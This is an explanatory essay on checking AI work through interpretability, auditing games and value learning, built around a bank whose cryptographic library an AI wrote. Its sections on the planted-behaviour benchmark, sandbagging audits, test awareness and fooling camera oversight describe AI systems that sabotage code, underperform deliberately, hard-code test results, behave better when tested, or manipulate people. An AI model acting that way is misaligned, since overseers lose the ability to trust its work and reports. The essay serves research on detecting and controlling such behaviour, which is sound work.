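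Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check its work by camera. The goal is clear, because everyone agrees on what it means for the diamond to be in the vault. Extra cameras help until the system finds a plan that fools those too. But to predict the video correctly, the system's computation must have taken the tampering into account. The system can find such a plan without any motive to steal, just by searching for plans that look good on camera. A bank that rewards an AI system when its code passes review sets up a similar search.

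ARC wants to train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People would train it on simple cases where they know the answer and hope that it stays honest in cases they can't judge. Christiano and colleagues explain why it might not. Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, and let $x$ be the plan and the video that a person sees. Training could produce either of two reporters:

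- The direct translator gives $D(z)$, an answer based on what the predictor represents about the room.
- The human simulator gives $H(x)$, the answer that a person would give after watching the video.

In every training case $D(z) = H(x)$, so the honest reporter and the human simulator both score perfectly, and we can't tell which one training will produce. But if the diamond is gone and the video still shows it, $D(z)$ is "no" and $H(x)$ is "yes". Mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the data better than the honest reporter does.

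A model's internals are a second source of evidence because two cases that look the same to a person can have different internal states. If people train a tool on their own judgements, it may only repeat them, as the human simulator does, and that evidence is lost. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The approach also depends on the model knowing the truth. If the model weakened the keys by mistake, it has no hidden knowledge for researchers to find. Interpretability is therefore more useful against sabotage than against honest error, and researchers disagree about which matters more.

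### Reading the internal state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. The value of this list at one layer is an activation, written $h$ below. In a simple case, Cywiński and Ryd (2025) look for a secret word, such as "dance", in the residual stream of a model that gives hints about it. Finding the word would show that the model represents it. Evidence of sabotage has to show more than that, because a model writing a cryptographic library will represent backdoors even if it is trying to avoid them.

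The simplest tool is a linear probe, which computes a score from the activation:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score is high on one set of examples and low on another. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained a deception probe by telling a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character and then giving it a true or false statement. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* suggests a probe for whether a model is writing secure or insecure code. Probes are attractive because activations reflect the model's own reasoning and are hard for the model to control. The main risk is that a probe may not work on cases unlike its training examples. Researchers usually have to make up examples of bad work, and the flaws they make up may differ from those a capable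 model would plant.

A probe for sabotage would have to score higher when a model does a task badly on purpose than when the same model makes an honest mistake on the same task. It would also need very few false alarms, because honest work is likely to be much more common than sabotage. Suppose one output in 1,000 is sabotaged, and a probe flags 90% of the sabotaged outputs and 1% of the honest ones. Only about one flagged output in twelve would then be sabotage.

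A probe looks for one thing that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features, which are directions $d_i$ in the space of activations, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

The number $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at that token. The autoencoder learns its features without labels. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, so the name is their interpretation and may be wrong. The dictionary that Anthropic used to study Claude Opus 4.5 had about three million features. One feature that seemed to represent fraud or deception often fired when a user asked the model to play a human character, even in harmless role-play. A feature named "backdoor" would probably fire on a comment that warns programmers about backdoors.

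Researchers can test whether a feature matters by estimating its effect on the output. If $y$ measures how strongly the model favours a particular line of code, removing feature $i$ changes $y$ by roughly $-a_i\, d_i \cdot \partial y / \partial h$. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, the company uses gradients like this to identify causally important features in Claude Mythos Preview. This rules out features that are active but don't affect the output. A causal effect doesn't establish sabotage, because a careful programmer's thoughts about backdoors also influence their code. To establish sabotage, researchers would have to show that removing the feature removes the weakness in the code without making the rest of the model's work worse.

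An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Its answers are much easier to use than a list of features, but they can be fluent and wrong. An oracle may also infer what the text was about and describe what a typical writer of it would be thinking, which is the human simulator problem again. A good test would use two models that produce identical text, only one of which has a hidden purpose. If the oracle describes both in the same way, its answers provide no more information than the text does.

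### Auditors against planted behaviours

Researchers test these tools by planting a behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The behaviour closest to what the bank fears is hard-coding the expected test results for an impossible programming problem and presenting this as a complete solution. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behaviours.

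An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone.

Across four groups of models, access to the model's internals improved the agent's success rate by about zero on average. The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the lighter training against confession. For these, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed near 34%. With heavier training against confession, the agent did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

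One tool caused much of this. It added a "direction of honesty" to a model's activations, and the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. The other four tools raised the rate by roughly three percentage points on average. Tools that had a second model write many varied prompts and collect the replies used no internal information and did much better, with success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%.

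Some gains were much larger than the averages. In one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 with a feature dictionary and 14 with activation oracles, though two of the prompting tools reached 15. With the models that hard-coded test results, the dictionary produced relevant features, such as one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent learned the topic from these features but not the purpose, so it asked general questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tools and agents, and expect it may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger investigator would probably get more out of the same tools.

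The bank can't use *AuditBench* to estimate how often it would accuse an honest model, because every model in the benchmark was hiding a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect in a model's internal representations, because narrow training of this kind changes only a small part of them.

### Auditors against deliberate underperformance

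Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, did measure false alarms. They studied sandbagging, where a model hides its ability by doing worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, of which two underperformed deliberately and three were harmless. A second team of three or four people had to work out which were which. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

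| Model | Sandbagging? | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than chance. At the end of the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. They probably exaggerated some of their figures, because winning required at least 90% confidence that a sandbagger was sandbagging. But they were suspicious of all three harmless models, and a bank that acted on their report would have rejected those and bought Cedar, the worst model.

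In an auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, the team looking for sandbagging relied mainly on transcripts and prompting. Their deception probe gave higher scores on one model, Cedar, across many tasks, and more consistently than on any other model, but they didn't trust the probe enough to act on it. After the game, Taylor and colleagues compared Cedar when it was sandbagging with Cedar working at full ability. The probe's scores were significantly higher when Cedar was sandbagging, even after they controlled for whether the answers were right. This is close to the evidence a sabotage probe needs, because it separates deliberate failure from ordinary failure in a single model.

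The probes failed elsewhere, however. When the auditors told Oak to underperform, the probes' scores didn't rise, which at least showed that these probes were unreliable. On Baobab, the probes gave high scores to harmless text. Maple's scores looked suspicious against a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not against a larger and more varied one. Even a correct alarm may have little influence, because people can quote a suspicious line from a transcript to their colleagues, but a high probe score gives them nothing specific to discuss.

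Neither transcripts nor probes exposed Cedar in the second phase. The auditors then trained as many models as time allowed on one correct answer to a task and checked whether each suddenly improved on the rest of that task. Cedar improved a great deal, but some harmless models also improved. The bank could not easily use this method for its library because it would need a correct example and a reliable way to score the results.

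Transcript reading had worked better in a trial game with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The two games together involved only ten models and one team of auditors, so these results don't give a reliable success rate. They do show that the probe carried information the transcripts lacked, and that the auditors couldn't tell at the time how much to trust it.

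### Test awareness in Claude Opus 4.5

Developers now use these tools on models before release. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.5 for sandbagging by having another model grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Apart from refusals on one test, every suspicious case that a researcher reviewed was the grader's mistake. According to the system card, this check would probably miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentioned, and a preliminary look at the model's internals found no sign of sandbagging on certain biology tests.

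The model's internal features were more informative in a case of omission. In one test, an early version of Opus 4.5 ran a web search, and an auditing agent returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model answered the user's question without mentioning these results. As it answered, features that researchers had linked to ignoring prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) were active, and so was a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly identified the results as fake but represented its silence as a kind of concealment. Someone who saw only the feature for holding back thoughts might have reported that the model was deceptive. The other features pointed to an innocent motive that was not evident from the answer alone.

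Internal evidence has been most useful in showing whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that does can behave well until the test is over. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the predecessor to Opus 4.5, researchers found representations of being in a test that grew stronger over the course of training on some of Anthropic's evaluations. They then inhibited these representations. One common way to do this is to remove the part of each activation that lies along the relevant direction, a vector $v$ of length 1:

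$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Misaligned behaviour increased moderately when the researchers changed the representation, which suggests that the original tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a feature's name, but the researchers would still have to remove random directions for comparison, since any damage to a model can make it behave worse.

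For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the parts of training that it suspected of teaching the model to recognise tests. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that the model ended up much less aware of tests and much less misaligned, and he guesses that test awareness explains little of the improvement in alignment. The system card is more cautious, describing the changes as partly effective and reporting that the model remarked on being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

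The problem has continued in later models. In findings quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, and that inhibiting this awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Opus 4.8 remarked more often than the models just before it that it was being tested. Overseers who count such remarks will miss awareness that a model doesn't put into words, but they can find evidence of it in the model's internals.

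### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method for finding concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. They call it the Jacobian lens. A small change to an activation in the middle of a model also changes its final layer, both at that token and at later ones. The researchers measure this effect at many positions in 1,000 texts and average the results. For layer $\ell$, this gives a matrix

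$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the step that normally turns the final layer into scores for words:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

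The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could mention in many situations, and plays down those that happen to affect the next word of one text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code that contained a bug, the list showed that it had detected the bug. A small set of these unspoken words seems to contribute to the model's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning.

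The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in readings from a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. In some tests of Anthropic's models, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, and removing the corresponding representations could bring out hidden malicious tendencies. If the bank's library came from a model whose readings showed "trick" as it wrote the key-generation code, the bank would have good reason to check that code.

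Gurnee and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens as imperfect. In its basic form it finds only concepts that fit in a single token, its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and most of what a model computes lies outside the set of unspoken words. A plan with several steps probably has to pass through that set, but a habit of writing slightly weak code might not. The word "secretly" could also appear for innocent reasons in a library designed to keep secrets. Two trained examples show that the lens can detect bad intentions, but not how often it would miss them or raise a false alarm. The logit lens, an older and cruder related method, gave little benefit in *AuditBench*, which came out before the Jacobian lens.

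### What a partly independent signal is worth

The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can give whatever answers its overseers want but can't easily fake its own computation. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025), a leading interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, says he once believed that interpretability could therefore lead to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks people who make this argument see the flaws in judging a model by its behaviour but overlook equally serious flaws in reading its internals. His reasons include the errors in current tools and the lack of a ground truth to check their results against. It is also very hard to prove that deception is absent, because researchers who find no sign of it may have missed it.

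To get around the last problem, a reader of the essay suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. Nanda also doubts that understanding each part alone shows that the parts are safe in combination. Nobody is close to understanding a model as well as this plan requires, so finding no sign of sabotage will for some time be only weak evidence that there is none.

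Nanda still wants interpretability in the mix, because it can add a signal whose errors differ from those of other checks. The arithmetic supports him. If a check of the output misses a share $p_1$ of sabotaged outputs and a check of the internals misses a share $p_2$, the earlier formula for what two correlated checkers both miss becomes

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With $p_1 = 0.1$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, the two checks together miss 5% if they are independent and 6.5% if their correlation is 0.1. These rates are close to the 5.5% that the bank's two correlated checkers miss, so a mediocre check of the internals can help about as much as a good second reader.

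A detection method that misses half of all sabotage is acceptable only if it rarely raises false alarms. Flagging work by coin toss would also catch half of the sabotage, independently of any other check, but it would flag half of the honest work too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* is discouraging on this point, because false alarms were the auditors' most common error.

The independence isn't guaranteed either. People often label the examples that train a probe, and language models often help interpret features, so a blind spot in reading text can carry over to the tools. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related worry about Anthropic's evaluators, which come largely from the same family as the model they judge. On the other hand, companies train their products hard to sound friendly. Another commenter on Nanda's essay argues that internals may therefore be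 more faithful than outputs in real products, and that experiments on research models would understate this advantage.

AI control becomes more valuable when checks are this unreliable. It is research on limiting the harm an AI system could do if it were working against its overseers.

The bank can use a weak signal if it treats an alarm as a reason to look again. It would be foolish to reject a whole library because of one probe score, but an extra day of an auditor's time on the 200 lines where the score rose costs little, even if eleven alarms in twelve are false. The bank would need the developer's help, since companies that sell access to a model rarely let customers see its activations. The developer would also have to record the activations while the model was writing the library, because the finished code doesn't contain them.

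## What is value learning worth if checking is the constraint?

If the AI system that wrote the bank's library wanted what the bank wants, it would have no reason to weaken the keys, and the bank could accept a probe that misses half of all sabotage. Value learning, research on having AI systems infer human preferences or values from behaviour, feedback or deliberation, is one attempt to build such a system. It mostly addresses intent, so it should lose some priority if checking is the bottleneck. How much depends on whether it gives a system a motive to do what people want or only knowledge of what they want, because knowing exactly what the bank fears would also help a system sabotage it.

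### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The machine then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine instead observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function that the person is pursuing. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted models of how people and animals learn, and a way to give machines a goal. A reward function is often a much shorter description than a list of actions, and engineers have used inferred rewards to guide self-driving cars in places that were new to the cars.

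Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward, since any behaviour is optimal if every action scores zero. The machine also has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. Suppose an engineer picks the safer of two designs 88% of the time. The formula implies that $\beta$ times the difference in $Q$ between the designs is about 2. That product could come from an engineer who cares a lot about safety but chooses carelessly, or from one who cares less but chooses carefully.

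Developers of language models use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns a reward that accounts for their choices. This works badly for the bank's library, because people who can't see a backdoor will reward tidy code that contains one. Value learning from feedback on hard-to-judge work therefore needs good checking first.

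### A game with a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward and adopt it. A robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. Standard IRL also assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there, which rules out teaching. They propose a game for two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$:

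$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in, $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. $\Theta$ is the set of preferences the human might have. $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and preference, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. At the start, the human learns the true preference $\theta$ and the robot does not. Both then act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the human has a reason to teach it to the robot.

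In their example, $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$ to the human, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expected the human to choose this way would conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, guess 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

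Finding the best joint plan is easier than in most games with hidden information, because the robot only has to keep track of the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen preferences, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. The game assumes the human knows $\theta$. The best joint plan also requires both players to follow an agreed strategy, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is unrealistic. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the game and relaxes its assumption that the human is rational.

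### Asking people what they value

Other researchers ask people directly. In Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), developers write a list of principles. A model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then judges which of two answers fits them better. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project later asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, and trained a model on the result. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues asked groups of people for their opinions on a divisive question. A language model drafted a statement for each group and revised it after the group criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

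People can read and dispute the text these methods produce, which they usually can't do with an inferred reward function. But agreeing on a text doesn't show that a model trained on it will follow it.

### What a crisp goal leaves for value learning to do

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on what the bank values. A complete theory of human ethics would not help an auditor determine whether an attacker can predict the keys, or a reviewer determine whether an experiment had a proper control group. People already agree on what success would be in work like this. Language models can also explain what a backdoor is and why banks object to them, so a lack of information would not be the reason a model planted one.

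Better descriptions of human values also don't make a system care about them. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, summarises Alex Turner's criticism of a popular plan. The plan is to capture what people want in a loss function (the score that training tries to reduce), train a system with it, and get the system to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. The bank could describe its wishes perfectly and still not know how to get the system to act on them.

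Supporters of value learning can reply that some goals are about values, that no check covers every decision, and that a system with good values needs less checking.

### Goals that depend on values

Guaranteed safe AI needs a safety specification, which a verifier can't supply. A rule that no power line may overheat is precise, but the specification for a grid controller must also cover the choice, in a shortage, between cutting off a factory and cutting off two thousand homes. Testers who look for harmful behaviour also need a standard of harm before they can begin.

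This is correct, but it applies to tasks without a precise goal, where checking may not be the only bottleneck. The argument also favours some kinds of value learning over others. A reward function inferred from behaviour is often a neural network, and a proof that a plan scores well on a neural network would reassure few people. Deliberation could produce an explicit rule, such as the order in which to cut off customers, that people can criticise and a verifier can use. People may hardly need to deliberate about the worst outcomes, since nearly everyone agrees that the controller shouldn't cut power to intensive care or disable its own monitor.

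### Decisions that nobody checks

The bank's contract says nothing about many of the choices in its library. Suppose an AI system makes $N$ decisions in a project, people leave a share $u$ of them unchecked, and the system gets a share $e$ of those wrong. The number of errors that get through is

$$N u e$$

If a system makes 10,000 decisions, 5% go unchecked, and 10% of the unchecked ones are wrong, 50 errors get through. Halving either the unchecked share or the error rate reduces this to 25. Because the two rates multiply, it makes sense to work on whichever is easier to reduce, whereas in Liang's model of human effort the terms add up, so the largest one matters most. The easier one could be the error rate, which teaching the system what people want would reduce.

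This is a good argument for value learning when the errors are unintentional. A hostile author would sabotage one of the 500 unchecked decisions, and knowing the bank's preferences would only help it choose which.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is one of the more useful ideas for dealing with honest errors. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, the machine treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, and takes into account the situation it was written for. Suppose the bank wrote its contract for servers in a locked room, and someone then asks the system to adapt the library for payment cards, which a thief can hold and measure. A system that treated the contract as complete would ignore leaks through power use, whereas one that treated it as evidence would infer that the author wasn't thinking about cards and ask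 about such leaks.

### Can trust replace checking?

A system that people rightly trust needs less checking. Liang allows for checking to take less effort as trust rises, but notes that people need experience in proportion to the size of the task to work out how far to trust a system.

The amount of experience needed can be very large. If auditors check $n$ pieces of work and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about $3/n$. To show that fewer than one library in 10,000 has a backdoor, they would have to examine about 30,000 libraries, each thoroughly enough to find any backdoor. The bank wanted to trust the system because it couldn't do this for even one library. The result would also apply only if the system behaved the same way when nobody was checking. Evidence about how developers made the system, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes from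 evidence about its outputs, might justify trust sooner.

The bank could instead try to infer the system's values from its behaviour, as IRL does with people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

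Imagine an engineer who always rejects code that writes keys to a log file:

| How the engineer chooses | What the engineer wants | Predicted behaviour | How to help the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action for the goal | Secret keys ($R$) | Rejects the code | Protect the keys |
| Picks the worst action for the goal | Leaked keys ($-R$) | Rejects the code | Leak the keys |
| Follows a fixed rule whatever the goal | Anything or nothing | Rejects the code | Unknown |

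To get the second row, define an anti-rational planner $-p$ that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

To get the third, define a planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward. All three explanations predict the engineer's behaviour perfectly.

More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward remains possible, and whatever the machine does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Some of the older ambiguities in IRL are less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behavior is best, and watching a rational person in enough different environments resolves much of the remaining ambiguity.

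When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The fixed-rule explanation only has to include the policy, which every explanation has to include in some form, so it is among the simplest. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for chocolate more than how much they would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the anti-rational and fixed-rule explanations for any reasonable programming language, but their argument that the sensible explanation is more complex is informal.

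Nobody will seriously conclude that the engineer is trying to leak keys and failing every time. People rule this out using what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Humans share many of these beliefs, but it is much less clear that they apply to an AI system. A clean record is consistent with a system that wants secure software, but also with one that wants something else and expects clean work to earn it more access. The second explanation is worth taking seriously.

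Looking inside the system could help. In another of their examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. She calls in both cases but runs a different algorithm in each, so someone who could read the algorithm would know her motive. That person would have to know that a variable named "probability of winning" really represents that. Researchers who name the features of a language model have the same problem.

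A system that acts on uncertain values can also be dangerous in its own right. Suppose it expects to achieve 5 units of what a person wants if it leaves them alone. It could also manipulate them into pursuing a goal that is very easy to satisfy. It gives a 1% probability that satisfying this goal is what really matters to them, which would be worth 100 units, and expects 4.5 units otherwise. Manipulation then has an expected value of

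$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 4.5 \approx 5.5$$

so the system prefers it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if a person is less than fully rational, the system can gain even without the improbable goal, by taking control away from them.

### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks how to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and thinks even this version is still wide open.

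Christiano's argument concerns systems that should do better than people. A perfect model of an expert lets a machine imitate the expert, mistakes included. To do better, the machine also needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but accuracy doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones, since the model has to predict both. Christiano therefore thinks modelling human error is the main part of the problem. He also suspects that cognitive science may eventually find that the question of what counts as a mistake has no well-defined answer.

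*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that assumes the student is rational apart from random slips can't tell whether they underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. One that assumes the student simply overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that they enjoy writing at night, and delete the draft so they can write it again.

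Christiano still calls goal inference a particularly promising approach, because people can build useful systems with it now. He thinks simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains. A machine can learn to drive from one place to another this way, but probably not to design a city or run a company.

### What later work can recover

Researchers have since looked for true assumptions that are strong enough to make inference possible. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and that they are either close to optimal or have known goals in some of the tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents planned routes on a grid, and used it to infer the agents' goals. Learning the biases in this way sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than a standard exact algorithm,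 and this hurt performance more than learning the biases helped.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues had more success in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* with a specific model of limited planning, in which people plan a little, act, and plan again. Their system can infer a goal even from a plan that fails. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly reports that modelling particular kinds of irrationality can improve reward inference. But in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that nobody will ever have a completely accurate model of how preferences lead to behaviour, except possibly in very narrow domains. They therefore study how wrong a model can be before it gives misleading answers.

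People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries different kinds of film and gradually settles on favourites. If an observer knows only that this person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn to recommend the best kind of film by copying the person's last choice. But no method can guarantee to learn how much the person likes the other kinds.

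An observer can learn more if the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern and the observer knows $\beta$, because the choice frequencies then show how much more the person values one option than another. With $\beta = 1$, someone who watches thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30% of the time values thrillers more by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. This measurement is possible because the person sometimes makes worse choices. Whether real people choose this way is again a question about human error.

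Biased perception is harder to detect. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, imagine a user who notices only some of the good results. If an option works 80% of the time and the user notices half of its successes, the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option works 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the user's choices can only guess which of the two it is watching. The observer can detect confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe, by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The same test can fail for a user who overlooks a fixed share of successes. It also requires the system to sabotage the user's results, which few people would want an assistant to do.

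All of these answers add assumptions, so they are consistent with the impossibility result. Language models probably provide a more important answer in practice. They are trained on a vast number of human judgements about motives and mistakes, and can usually infer that the student misjudged the time. This relies on treating what people say about themselves and each other as good evidence, which is another normative assumption, though a sensible one. The training gives a model much of the *knowledge* that value learning was supposed to provide, but having that knowledge does not show that the model will act on it.

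### Honesty without a theory of values

The bank can ask for honest reporting and reliable instruction-following, which are less than good values and don't require a theory of what humans value. Its auditors would save a lot of work if the system honestly reported which tests it had run, which 300 lines it was least sure of, and whether it had weakened anything on purpose. They would save more if the system reliably followed an instruction to use the standard key generator and change nothing else.

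Overseers can also test for honesty more easily than for good values, because there is no comparable set of right answers for human values. They can check the computer's logs when a model says it ran a test, or ask it about flaws they planted. Apollo Research's impossible programming task exposed GPT-5.5's false claims in a similar way.

An AI's honesty is still hard to establish in cases that people can't check. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI guarding a diamond when people can't tell whether the diamond is still there. Solving ethics would not help them find out. In a talk on alignment research, Christiano likewise treats inferring human preferences and verifying a system's properties as separate subgoals.

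A system trained to be honest can still be wrong about its own work, and one trained to be obedient may help a thief who gives it instructions. Developers therefore have to make a value judgment about which instructions a system should refuse, though a short list of prohibitions covers many of the worst cases. When instructions don't settle what to do, a reader of Christiano's essay suggests that the system should preserve people's ability to choose, even if that predictably satisfies their preferences less well. This seems the better default for a bank that can't check what its system has inferred about the bank's preferences.

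### Which parts keep their priority

Methods that turn values into readable rules keep most of their usefulness if checking is what limits oversight. Once people have agreed on the rules, a verifier, an automated checker or a court can use them. Without that agreement, nobody can check very much about systems with open-ended effects. Deliberation and written principles therefore deserve more support than methods that produce only a score.

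Work on uncertainty about goals also keeps much of its value, because many decisions will always go unchecked. A system that treats instructions as evidence of what people want, and asks about the gaps, will make fewer honest mistakes in those decisions. The bank can test this quite easily by leaving something important out of a contract and seeing whether the system asks about it.

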